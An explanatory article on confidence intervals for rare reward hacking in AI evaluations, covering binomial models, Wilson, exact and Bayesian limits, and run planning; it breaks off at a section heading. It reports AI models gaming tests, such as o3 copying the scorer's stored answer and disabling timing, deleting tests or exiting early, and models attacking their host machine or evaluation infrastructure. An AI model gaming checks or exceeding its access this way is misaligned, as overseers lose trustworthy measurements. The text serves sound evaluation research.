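# Confidence Intervals for Rare Reward Hacking in AI Evaluations

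## Reward hacking as a rate

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a task's scoring or setup instead of doing what its designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI system receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that increase them. Evaluators now also use it for cheating on tests, where the score does not change the model.

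*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) gives a clear example from programming. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scoring code computed the correct answer, ran and timed o3's kernel, and compared the two results. o3's kernel skipped the computation. It searched the running scoring program for the answer that program had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the scorer recorded a correct answer in almost no time. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists cruder hacks, including deleting or editing the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal that means success.

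Examples like these show that a model can hack. How often it does so is a separate question, and answering it takes a count.

### Runs, events and the AISI study

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task under one prompt. An event is a run that contains at least one reward hack, so a run with five hacks still counts as one event. The hack rate is the probability that a run contains a hack, for a stated model, task set, prompt set and settings. The number of events divided by the number of runs gives an estimate of this rate.

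The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made such a count in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tasks in which a model must find a "flag", a string of characters inside a simulated computer system, by reverse-engineering code or exploiting security flaws. Because the tasks themselves involve hacking, each has a scope and a set of rules that define what is allowed. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope or breaks the rules, and the model takes it to reach its goal by a route the task should not permit. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the machine they were running on, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. A second AI model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. Because this monitor can miss some, AISI treats its rates as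 lower bounds.

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that the other four models also had 475 runs each, so their counts can be calculated from the published percentages. The last column uses the Wilson method, a standard formula for confidence intervals on proportions.

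| Model | Runs with a detected attempt (of 475) | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, so GPT-5.4's 14.1% is not the share of flags it obtained by cheating. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand, and they knew of no cheat that had made it into their published capability results.

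### The binomial model

The usual way to put uncertainty on a count like 67 is the binomial model. It assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs n in advance, that every run has the same probability p of containing a hack, and that the outcome of one run has no bearing on another. The probability of seeing exactly k events is then

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The product of powers is the probability of one particular sequence with k hacks in it, and the binomial coefficient counts how many such sequences there are. The expected count is np and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Suppose a model's true rate is 14%. Over 475 runs, the expected count is 66.5 and the standard deviation is 7.6, so about 95% of such studies would find between 52 and 81 hacks. An evaluator who repeated the 475 runs and counted 58 hacks would have no reason to think the model had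 changed.

All of these assumptions can fail. For example, an evaluator might run the test until the first hack appears, then estimate the rate as one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 1%, this estimate averages 4.7%, because a hack that appears early produces a very large estimate. Choosing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias.

The assumption of equal probabilities is false for most evaluations, since models are more likely to hack some tasks than others. AISI's narrow cyber suite has 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Five runs of each would make 475, so this is a natural but unconfirmed guess at the design. The average rate across tasks is still meaningful, but the binomial formula no longer gives its spread exactly. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because runs that share a task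 or a prompt tend to turn out alike.

### What a confidence interval means

The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 11.3% to 17.5%. If AISI repeated its study many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, provided the statistical model behind the calculation held. This share, called coverage, describes the method and not any single interval, which either contains the true rate or doesn't.

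Claiming a 95% probability that GPT-5.4's true rate lies between 11.3% and 17.5% requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the study began. Under ideal conditions, a second study's estimate falls inside the first study's interval only about 83% of the time, not 95%, because the second study has sampling error of its own.

The interval's width reflects only chance variation from run to run, and in practice the sources of error it leaves out are probably the bigger danger. If the monitor misses a third of all attempts, the interval surrounds the wrong rate, and collecting more runs only narrows it around that rate. New tasks, different wording of the rules or another set of tools could each change the rate by far more than three percentage points, and the interval doesn't account for such changes.

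### Three rates that share a name

Reports often give "the" hack rate of a model. At least three quantities go by that name, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let p(x) be the hack rate under one exact prompt x, including the task and the setup. This is the prompt-specific rate. An evaluation that covers many prompts and tasks estimates an average,

$$\bar{p} = \sum_x w(x)\, p(x)$$

where the weights w(x) add up to one and reflect how many runs the evaluator gave to each prompt. The rate in real use has the same form, but x now ranges over everything that users ask and the weights are the shares of actual traffic. Changing the weights can change the answer enormously while the model stays exactly as it was.

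METR's results for o3 show how much the rate of reward hacking can vary with the tasks. METR found a hack in all 21 runs of one task, which asked the model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Across RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that includes this one, it found hacks in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. Across HCAST, a broader suite of software tasks, it found them in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggests that the rate is higher on RE-Bench because its tasks let the model see the entire scoring function, though it also mentions task difficulty and differences in the surrounding software.

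The 0.7% figure averages over groups of tasks with very different observed hacking rates. All eight HCAST hacks that METR found came from two groups, where o3 hacked in a third of its 24 combined runs. METR found none in the other 1,063 runs. The 0.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk on almost any individual task.

An average over a fixed set of tasks also differs from an average over all the tasks that might have been in the set. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for test scores. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for the questions actually in a test and "generalized accuracy" for the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for chance in which questions were included. The same applies to hack rates. AISI's 14.1% describes GPT-5.4 on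 AISI's tasks, and a claim about cyber tasks of that general kind is more uncertain.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) argues that ordinary test suites reveal little about how often a model will misbehave after release. Evaluators pick prompts because they provoke failures, and models can often tell a test from a real conversation. When the OpenAI team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

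Williams and colleagues instead take real conversations, remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write one, and count the misbehaviour. They tracked, among other behaviours, "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated and live environments rather than to changes in what users asked. The sample behind the 35.2 figure excluded business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with file attachments.

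### Choosing the denominator

If 100 of 1,000 runs pass the tests, ten of them by a hack, then the model hacked its way to a pass in 1% of runs, and 10% of its passes are fake. The first rate measures how often the behaviour happens, while the second helps someone decide whether to trust a pass. On harder tasks, honest passes become scarce, so the share of passes that are fake can rise even while hacks per run fall. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, measures cheating as a share of all samples that pass the visible tests in one of its measures.

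Numerators vary just as much. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the centre's old evaluation records and counted only runs in which cheating had produced a successful solution. These made up at least 0.3% of all records on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and at least 4.8% on a test built around known software vulnerabilities. The 0.3% is not comparable with AISI's 14.1%, which counts attempts to cheat and comes from different tasks.

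The rate also changes when counted per task. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks, eight times per task, for 208 runs per model. It found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), and only eight of those attempts earned any reward (0.3% of runs). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with 11 attempts in 208 runs (5.3%). But seven of those attempts came from the eight runs of a single task, and the other four came from the 200 runs of the remaining 25 tasks. Argon attempted an exploit at least once on two or three of the 26 tasks, or roughly one in ten.

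The share of tasks with at least one hack depends heavily on the number of runs per task, so it means very little unless that number is reported too. If a model hacks a task in 2% of runs, an evaluator will see at least one hack in eight runs with probability $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%. With a hundred runs, the probability is 87%.

The last candidate is hacks per opportunity, which excludes runs where there was nothing to exploit. A rate over all runs mixes the model's inclination to hack with the number of loopholes the evaluator left open, and dividing by opportunities should separate the two. But somebody has to list the opportunities, and the list will omit loopholes nobody noticed. It is also unclear what should count as an opportunity. In OWE-Bench, the grader ran apart from the model's workspace, so tampering with it could never help, but some models tampered anyway. In one AISI task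 that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It is unclear whether that run had no opportunity or whether hacking was the only option it offered. Runs are the safer default denominator, if only because everyone can agree on how many there were.

### When the count is zero, one or two

With 67 events, AISI's figure for GPT-5.4 is fairly solid. The standard error as a fraction of the rate itself is

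$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

which for small p is close to one over the square root of the expected number of events. For GPT-5.4 this comes to about 11%. With two expected events it is about 70%. The precision of a low rate thus depends on how many hacks turn up, and a thousand clean runs can leave an evaluator with very little to go on.

If a model with a true hack rate of 1% is run 208 times, as in OWE-Bench, the binomial formula gives a 12% chance of no events, 26% of one, 27% of two and 16% of four or more. Three teams could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and publish rates of 0%, 0.5% and 1.9%. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would not help the first team because it has zero width when there are no events. Cole and colleagues counted no attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its 208 runs and warn that this does not establish absence.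 This warning matters more for smaller samples. Gui ran each model three times per task and marked a dash where no hack appeared, but a model that hacks a task in one run out of five would still get a dash about half the time.

Besides varying by chance, small counts are sensitive to how attempts are classified. In ten of the 38 OWE-Bench attempts, programs returned stored example parts in a computer-aided design task, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Excluding those ten reduces Kimi K3.1's count from three to zero, while removing three attempts from GPT-5.4's 67 would only lower its rate from 14.1% to 13.5%.

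More runs would help, but they are too expensive for some models. An OWE-Bench run can last up to 18 hours and costs an average of $105 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $235 with GPT-6 Astra, excluding hardware. At a true rate of 1%, an evaluator would need 6,700 runs to expect 67 events. Those runs would cost roughly $700,000 for Fable and $1.6 million for Astra, and the evaluator would then have to check the transcripts. DeepSeek's 208 runs cost less than $300 in model charges, so a larger sample may be feasible for that model. For the expensive models, evaluators will often have to work with a count of zero, one or two.

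## Confidence intervals for few or no events

### Why the textbook interval fails

Evaluators most often use two methods to put an interval on a rate, and according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) these are also the two that perform worst. The first is the textbook formula, which statisticians call the Wald interval. If k of n runs contain a hack, the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$ and the interval is

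$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The multiplier comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results approximately follow. The square root estimates the standard error, and it uses the observed rate because nobody knows the true one. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is zero too.

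Suppose a model hacks in 1% of runs and an evaluator makes 100 runs. The chance of seeing no hacks is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about 37% of such studies would produce an interval of zero width at 0%. Nearly all the others would produce an interval that contains 1%, because the lower limit exceeds 1% only when there are six or more hacks. The actual coverage is therefore about 63%. When there is exactly one hack, the interval contains the true rate, but it runs from −1% to 3% and so includes negative rates, which are impossible.

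Adding runs improves the Wald interval's coverage unevenly, with sudden drops. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for a true rate of 0.5%. It rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 runs, the upper limit for one event falls just below 0.5%, so the interval now misses the true rate in every study with exactly one event, which is about 15% of studies. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 runs and falls to 85.2% at 954.

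Many textbooks allow the Wald interval once the expected number of events reaches five or ten. An evaluator can't check that condition without knowing the true rate. The condition also isn't strict enough. Brown and colleagues show that coverage still falls to 90.5% at some rates in large samples with at least ten expected events.

The second common method is the percentile bootstrap. The evaluator draws n runs at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes the hack rate. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. If no observed run contains a hack, no resample does either, so the interval again has zero width.

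### The Wilson interval

*Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) is the usual source for a better formula, which is derived by turning a hypothesis test into an interval. The test checks whether the observed count is surprisingly far from what a candidate rate p predicts. The interval consists of every p that the test does not reject.

The choice of standard error is what separates the two methods. The Wald interval measures the gap between the candidate and the observed rate in units of a standard error computed at the observed rate. Wilson's interval comes from the score test, which computes the standard error at the candidate rate instead. A candidate survives if

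$$\frac{|\hat p - p|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} \le z$$

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality in p:

$$(n+z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 \le 0$$

The surviving candidates lie between the two roots, which are the limits of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With no events, $\hat p = 0$ and the quadratic shrinks to $(n+z^2)p^2 \le z^2 p$. The interval then runs from zero to

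$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

For 100 clean runs, this is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. The interval no longer collapses to a point, because the standard error is calculated at each candidate rate. At 2%, for example, the standard error is large enough that zero hacks in 100 runs does not rule out that rate. For one hack in 100 runs, the limits are 0.18% and 5.4%.

The centre of the Wilson interval is a little closer to 50% than the observed rate. For 95% confidence, it is almost the rate an evaluator would get by adding two imaginary hacks and two imaginary honest runs to the data. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into a method for teaching, which adds these four runs and then applies the Wald formula. For 0 hacks in 100 runs, the method gives an upper limit of 4.6%, noticeably higher than Wilson's.

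### Exact binomial limits

Both formulas so far lean on the bell curve, which is a poor description of counts that are nearly always zero, one or two. Clopper and Pearson avoided it in 1934 by working with the binomial probabilities themselves. Their upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed k would have a probability of only 2.5%. Their lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as k would have that probability:

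$$P(X \le k \mid p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \ge k \mid p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025$$

Software solves these equations through the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). With zero events the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit has a simple formula:

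$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For 100 clean runs it gives 3.6%.

This interval's coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate and the number of runs. The upper limit is too low only when the count lands in a lower tail with a total probability under 2.5%. Likewise, the lower limit is too high only when the count lands in an upper tail with a total probability under 2.5%, so the two kinds of miss can't add up to more than 5%. They usually add up to less because counts are whole numbers, so a tail rarely has a probability of exactly 2.5% and the method uses the next smaller one.

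### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the runs began. Beta distributions are convenient priors. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the evaluator then sees k hacks in n runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

$$\text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + n - k)$$

The prior thus acts like *a* hacks and *b* honest runs that the evaluator had already seen. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval.

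Two priors are common. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to all rates from 0 to 100%, while the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near both ends. The prior probability of a rate below 1% is 1% with the uniform prior and about 6% with the Jeffreys prior, so neither matches what most people would expect of a rare behaviour. The choice of prior matters most when there are few events. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit is 3.6% with the uniform prior and 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior.

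An interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end always excludes a rate of exactly zero, even when no events occur. With a uniform prior, 100 clean runs give an interval of 0.025% to 3.6%, so this method always misses a true rate below 0.025%. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem in the Jeffreys interval by setting its lower limit to zero when there are no events.

Another remedy is to take the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. For 100 runs with no reward hacking and a uniform prior, that range is zero to 2.9%. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found that for samples of 100 with an observed rate near zero, such intervals are shorter than Wilson's and have better coverage.

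### One-sided bounds and the rule of three

Evaluators who find no hacks usually want to know only how high the rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% upper bound spends the whole 5% at the top, so it is lower. With zero events, the exact one-sided bound is the rate at which n clean runs would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

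Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. For small p, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to −p, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. For 100 clean runs it gives 3%, while the exact value is 2.95%. The approximation is always slightly too high. The 3 applies to a one-sided 95% bound. A 99% bound uses 4.6/n, and Agresti and Coull give 3.69/n for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

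A clean record establishes little when it contains few runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 208 clean runs of OWE-Bench, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 1.4% if the runs were independent. Each dash in Gui's study represents three clean runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 100% for three runs, which is useless, and the exact bound is still 63%.

Evaluators should choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before they see the data. If they use exact limits but report the one-sided bound when the count is zero and a two-sided interval otherwise, coverage is guaranteed to be only 92.5%, because this allows up to a 5% chance that the true rate lies above the interval and up to a 2.5% chance that it lies below.

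A method that works well for two-sided intervals can also give poor one-sided bounds. Setting z to 1.645 in Wilson's formula should give a 95% upper bound, which is 2.6% for 100 clean runs. But if the true rate is just above 2.6%, about 7% of studies would see no hacks and report a bound that is too low, rather than the intended 5%. Brown and colleagues explain that most of these intervals, including Wilson's, make errors at the two ends that roughly cancel, which doesn't help someone who uses only one end. They find that the Jeffreys interval splits its errors more evenly. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) likewise finds that the Jeffreys interval's one-sided coverage doesn't drift between low and high rates as Wilson's does. For a claim that a rate is below some threshold, the exact bound is the safest of these and no harder to compute.

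### Limits for small counts

The table gives 95% limits, in percent, for the counts that evaluators of rare hacks are likely to see.

| Hacks / runs | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys | One-sided exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 20 | 0–16.1 | 0–16.8 | 0–11.7 | 13.9 |
| 0 / 40 | 0–8.8 | 0–8.8 | 0–6.0 | 7.2 |
| 0 / 100 | 0–3.7 | 0–3.6 | 0–2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0 / 300 | 0–1.3 | 0–1.2 | 0–0.8 | 1.0 |
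| 1 / 20 | 0.89–23.6 | 0.13–24.9 | 0.54–21.1 | 21.6 |
| 1 / 40 | 0.44–12.9 | 0.06–13.2 | 0.27–11.1 | 11.3 |
| 1 / 100 | 0.18–5.4 | 0.03–5.4 | 0.11–4.6 | 4.7 |
| 1 / 300 | 0.06–1.9 | 0.01–1.8 | 0.04–1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 / 20 | 5.2–36.0 | 3.2–37.9 | 4.4–34.9 | 34.4 |
| 3 / 40 | 2.6–19.9 | 1.6–20.4 | 2.2–18.7 | 18.3 |
| 3 / 100 | 1.0–8.5 | 0.62–8.5 | 0.85–7.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 / 300 | 0.34–2.9 | 0.21–2.9 | 0.28–2.6 | 2.6 |

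With 40 or more runs, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson upper limits never differ by more than about half a percentage point. The lower limits can differ much more proportionally. After one hack in 100 runs, Wilson's lower limit is seven times as high as Clopper–Pearson's, so an evaluator who wants to state a minimum hacking rate will get very different answers from the two methods.

The intervals are also wide with any method. One hack in 20 runs is an observed rate of 5%, which is compatible with a true rate of 1% or 20%.

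### Simulations with language-model evaluations in mind

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods at sample sizes common in AI evaluation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the Wald interval is based.) They studied accuracy scores, but the same mathematics applies to hack rates. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in total. They computed intervals for each data set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the results hardly changed.

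The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered too little at every size. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the stated level even in the smallest samples. Clopper–Pearson intervals covered more than they needed to and were wider as a result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score on independent questions. They decline to name a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, since the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. (They also simulated clustered questions, where Wilson's interval fails too.)

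Agresti and Coull had reached much the same result without simulation. For any true rate p, the coverage of a method is the total probability of the counts whose interval contains p:

$$C(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} I(k,p)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where I(k, p) is 1 if the interval for k events contains p, and 0 otherwise. They averaged this over all rates from 0 to 100%. With 100 runs, the average coverage is 92.2% for Wald, 95.1% for Wilson and 96.5% for Clopper–Pearson.

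### The same methods at a rate of 1%

Averages of this kind are a poor guide to how a method performs on rare events. When all rates are equally likely, only one in a hundred falls below 1%, so a method could fail badly there and still average 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also reran their test with other distributions and some fixed rates, but the lowest fixed rate was 5% (a success rate of 95%, in their terms), so their advice is untested at the lower rates where most reward-hacking evaluations need it.

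The formula for C(p) fills the gap. The next table gives the coverage, in percent, of nominal 95% intervals from 100 runs.

| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.17% | 15.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 0.5% | 39.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 1% | 63.3 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
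| 2% | 86.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 5% | 87.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 98.3 |

Both recommended methods still perform much better than the Wald interval. But when the true rate is 1%, their intervals contain it 92% of the time, which is about as poor as the average Wald coverage that prompted the warning.

Coverage falls short because Wilson's lower limit for three hacks in 100 runs is 1.03%, just above a true rate of 1%. At that true rate, about 8% of studies will find three or more hacks, and all of their intervals will miss it. At lower rates, the same problem occurs with a single hack, for which Wilson's lower limit is 0.177%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval misses whenever a study finds any hacks, so the coverage is the probability of finding none, which is 84%. Agresti and Coull calculated this dip in coverage and showed that larger samples move it to a lower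 true rate, about 0.18/n for n runs, but don't make it any smaller.

The uniform-prior interval's coverage also dips. With 100 runs, it falls below 79% when the true hack rate is just under 0.24%, the interval's lower limit for one observed hack.

In all of these misses, the interval lies entirely above the true rate. This is the less harmful kind of miss for an evaluator who wants assurance that hacking is rare, because it makes the model look worse than it is. It matters more to someone using the lower limit as evidence that a model hacks more often than some minimum rate, or more often than a developer has claimed.

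The Jeffreys interval can err in the more dangerous direction, with an upper limit that is too low. For 100 clean runs that limit is 2.5%, and at true rates just above it coverage falls to about 88%, mostly because 8% of studies have no hacks and so get a limit below the true rate. Brown and colleagues proposed fixes for both problems. For the Jeffreys interval, they replace the upper limit at zero events with the Clopper–Pearson one. For the Wilson interval, they replace the lower limits for one, two and three events with 0.051/n, 0.355/n and 0.818/n. With 100 runs and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval for three hacks then includes the true rate, which raises coverage from 92% to 98%. Standard software offers the original versions, so an evaluator has to make these changes by hand.

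### Average or guaranteed coverage

Statisticians have argued about Wilson and Clopper–Pearson for decades, and they agree on nearly all the numbers. They disagree about what "95%" should mean.

Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use confidence intervals take 95% to mean typical coverage over many problems, and that the worst case is a misleading standard. By typical coverage, the Wilson interval is much better than the Clopper–Pearson interval. With 100 runs, its coverage is closer to 95% for 96% of possible rates, and it falls below 90% for only 0.2% of them. Brown and colleagues agree, and call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on guaranteed coverage of at least 95%. A 95% interval that covers the true rate 98% of the time is wider than necessary because it doesn't use all the information in the runs.

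Several statisticians objected in comments printed with Brown and colleagues' article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta argued that covering too rarely is worse than covering too often. They also questioned whether guaranteeing 95% coverage makes intervals much longer. Computer searches can find intervals that keep coverage at or above 95% for every true rate and are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. In samples of 25, Corcoran and Mehta found that two such intervals were shorter on average than Wilson's for true rates below 10%.

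Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals are up to 10% longer at other rates. More fundamentally, they argued that almost all statistical models are approximations, so a guarantee derived from one is weaker than it seems. This argument is partly persuasive for AI evaluations, where runs often share tasks and prompts, so the binomial model is doubtful from the start. Still, a doubtful model is a poor reason to accept another error that is easy to avoid.

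For rare hacks, the case for exact (Clopper–Pearson) limits seems stronger, because the usual argument for Wilson depends on rates that nobody in this field expects to see. Wilson does badly at 0.2% of possible rates, and half of those lie just above zero, where a well-behaved model's hack rate may well be. Exact intervals are also only slightly wider there. With 100 runs and a true rate of 1%, the average width is 5.1 percentage points for Wilson and 5.2 for Clopper–Pearson, while coverage is 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper–Pearson.

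An evaluator who is confident that the rate is low has other options. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) tunes the Clopper–Pearson interval so that its average coverage is 95% over the rates the evaluator considers plausible. If those rates are near zero, the adjusted interval is shorter than Wilson's and has better coverage. But its coverage may be bad if the true rate is outside the range the evaluator considered plausible, and evaluations are run partly to detect such unexpected rates.

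*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* treats the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull intervals as reasonable, and prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity. Agresti–Coull avoids Wilson's dip in coverage because its lower limit is zero for a count of one as well as for a count of zero. But after 100 clean runs its upper limit is 4.6%, compared with 3.6% for Clopper–Pearson, which guarantees coverage. That is a lot of extra width to accept for easier arithmetic. Agresti and Coull later wrote that they preferred Wilson's interval for practical work and their own for teaching.

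With dozens of events, the choice of interval method hardly matters. For GPT-5.4's 67 cheating runs out of 475, the methods give bounds that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

### Planning the number of runs

The zero-event formula also works backwards. An evaluator who hopes to show that a hack rate is below some target r needs enough clean runs to make $(1-r)^n$ no more than 0.05, so

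$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

For a target of 1%, this takes 299 clean, independent runs. For 0.1% it takes 2,995, and for 0.01% nearly 30,000. Claude Fable 5.2 costs an average of $105 per run on OWE-Bench, so the 1% target would cost about $31,000 and the 0.1% target about $314,000.

A plan that allows no hacks can easily fail even when the true rate is below the 1% target. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean runs is only 22%. At 0.1% the chance is 74%, so about a quarter of such studies would fail to support the claim even though the true rate is a tenth of the target. Allowing a few hacks makes the study longer but more likely to succeed. The table shows the number of runs needed to keep the exact one-sided 95% bound at or below 1%.

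| Hacks allowed | Runs needed | Chance of success if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of success if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

If the true rate is well below the target, 473 runs with one hack allowed is a sensible compromise. If the true rate is only half the target, each of these plans is more likely to fail than succeed, and the evaluator needs either far more runs or a weaker claim.

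The evaluator has to pick a row before starting. Suppose a team plans 299 runs, finds one hack, and continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. Under either row alone, a model whose true rate is 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. Allowing the extension raises that chance to 7.6%, because the model can pass at either 299 or 473 runs.

Some studies aim to estimate a rate instead of bounding it. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that the margin of error should then be relative to the size of the rate, since a margin of one percentage point is tight for a rate of 30% and worthless for a rate of 0.3%. For a relative margin ε, the normal approximation gives

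$$n \approx \frac{z^2(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2 p}$$

Estimating a 1% rate to within half its value takes about 1,520 runs, which would produce about 15 hacks on average. Estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes about 15,350 runs.

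## What repeated runs of one fixed prompt can show

An evaluator who can do 1,000 runs could use the same prompt for all of them. Critics of this design often say that it gives only an upper bound on the hack rate. This can mean three things. The first is that the model may hack at a low rate even if none of the runs showed it, which is correct. The second is that a prompt built to tempt the model should produce more hacking than ordinary use, so the rate on that prompt is a ceiling for ordinary use. This depends on an assumption that is hard to check. The third is that the bound applies to the model's behaviour in general, which is false.

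### What a clean record says about the prompt

If a prompt produces no hacks in 1,000 independent runs, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of zero to 0.3% for the hack rate on that prompt. If users send the prompt 10,000 times a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 hacks a day on average.

One hack in 1,000 runs of a fixed prompt proves that the model's hack rate on that prompt isn't zero, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.0025% to 0.56%.

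A clean record also means little if the task offered nothing to exploit. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys that lure AI attackers away from real computer systems, therefore reports two results when a defence lets no attack through. The first is the exact upper limit over all valid runs, and the second is the same limit for only the tasks on which the attacker had succeeded in the control runs. Evaluators of reward hacking could do the same with tasks that some other model has hacked. If only 60 of 300 clean runs come from such tasks, the upper limit rises from 1.0% to 4.9%. When all the runs use a single prompt, either all of them count towards the second limit or none do.

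Sometimes the rate for one specific prompt is the right number to estimate. A developer may want to know whether a new version of a model still uses a known exploit, or a company may run the same automated job every night. In these cases it makes sense to run one prompt repeatedly, as long as the runs are independent draws.

### Repeats at temperature zero

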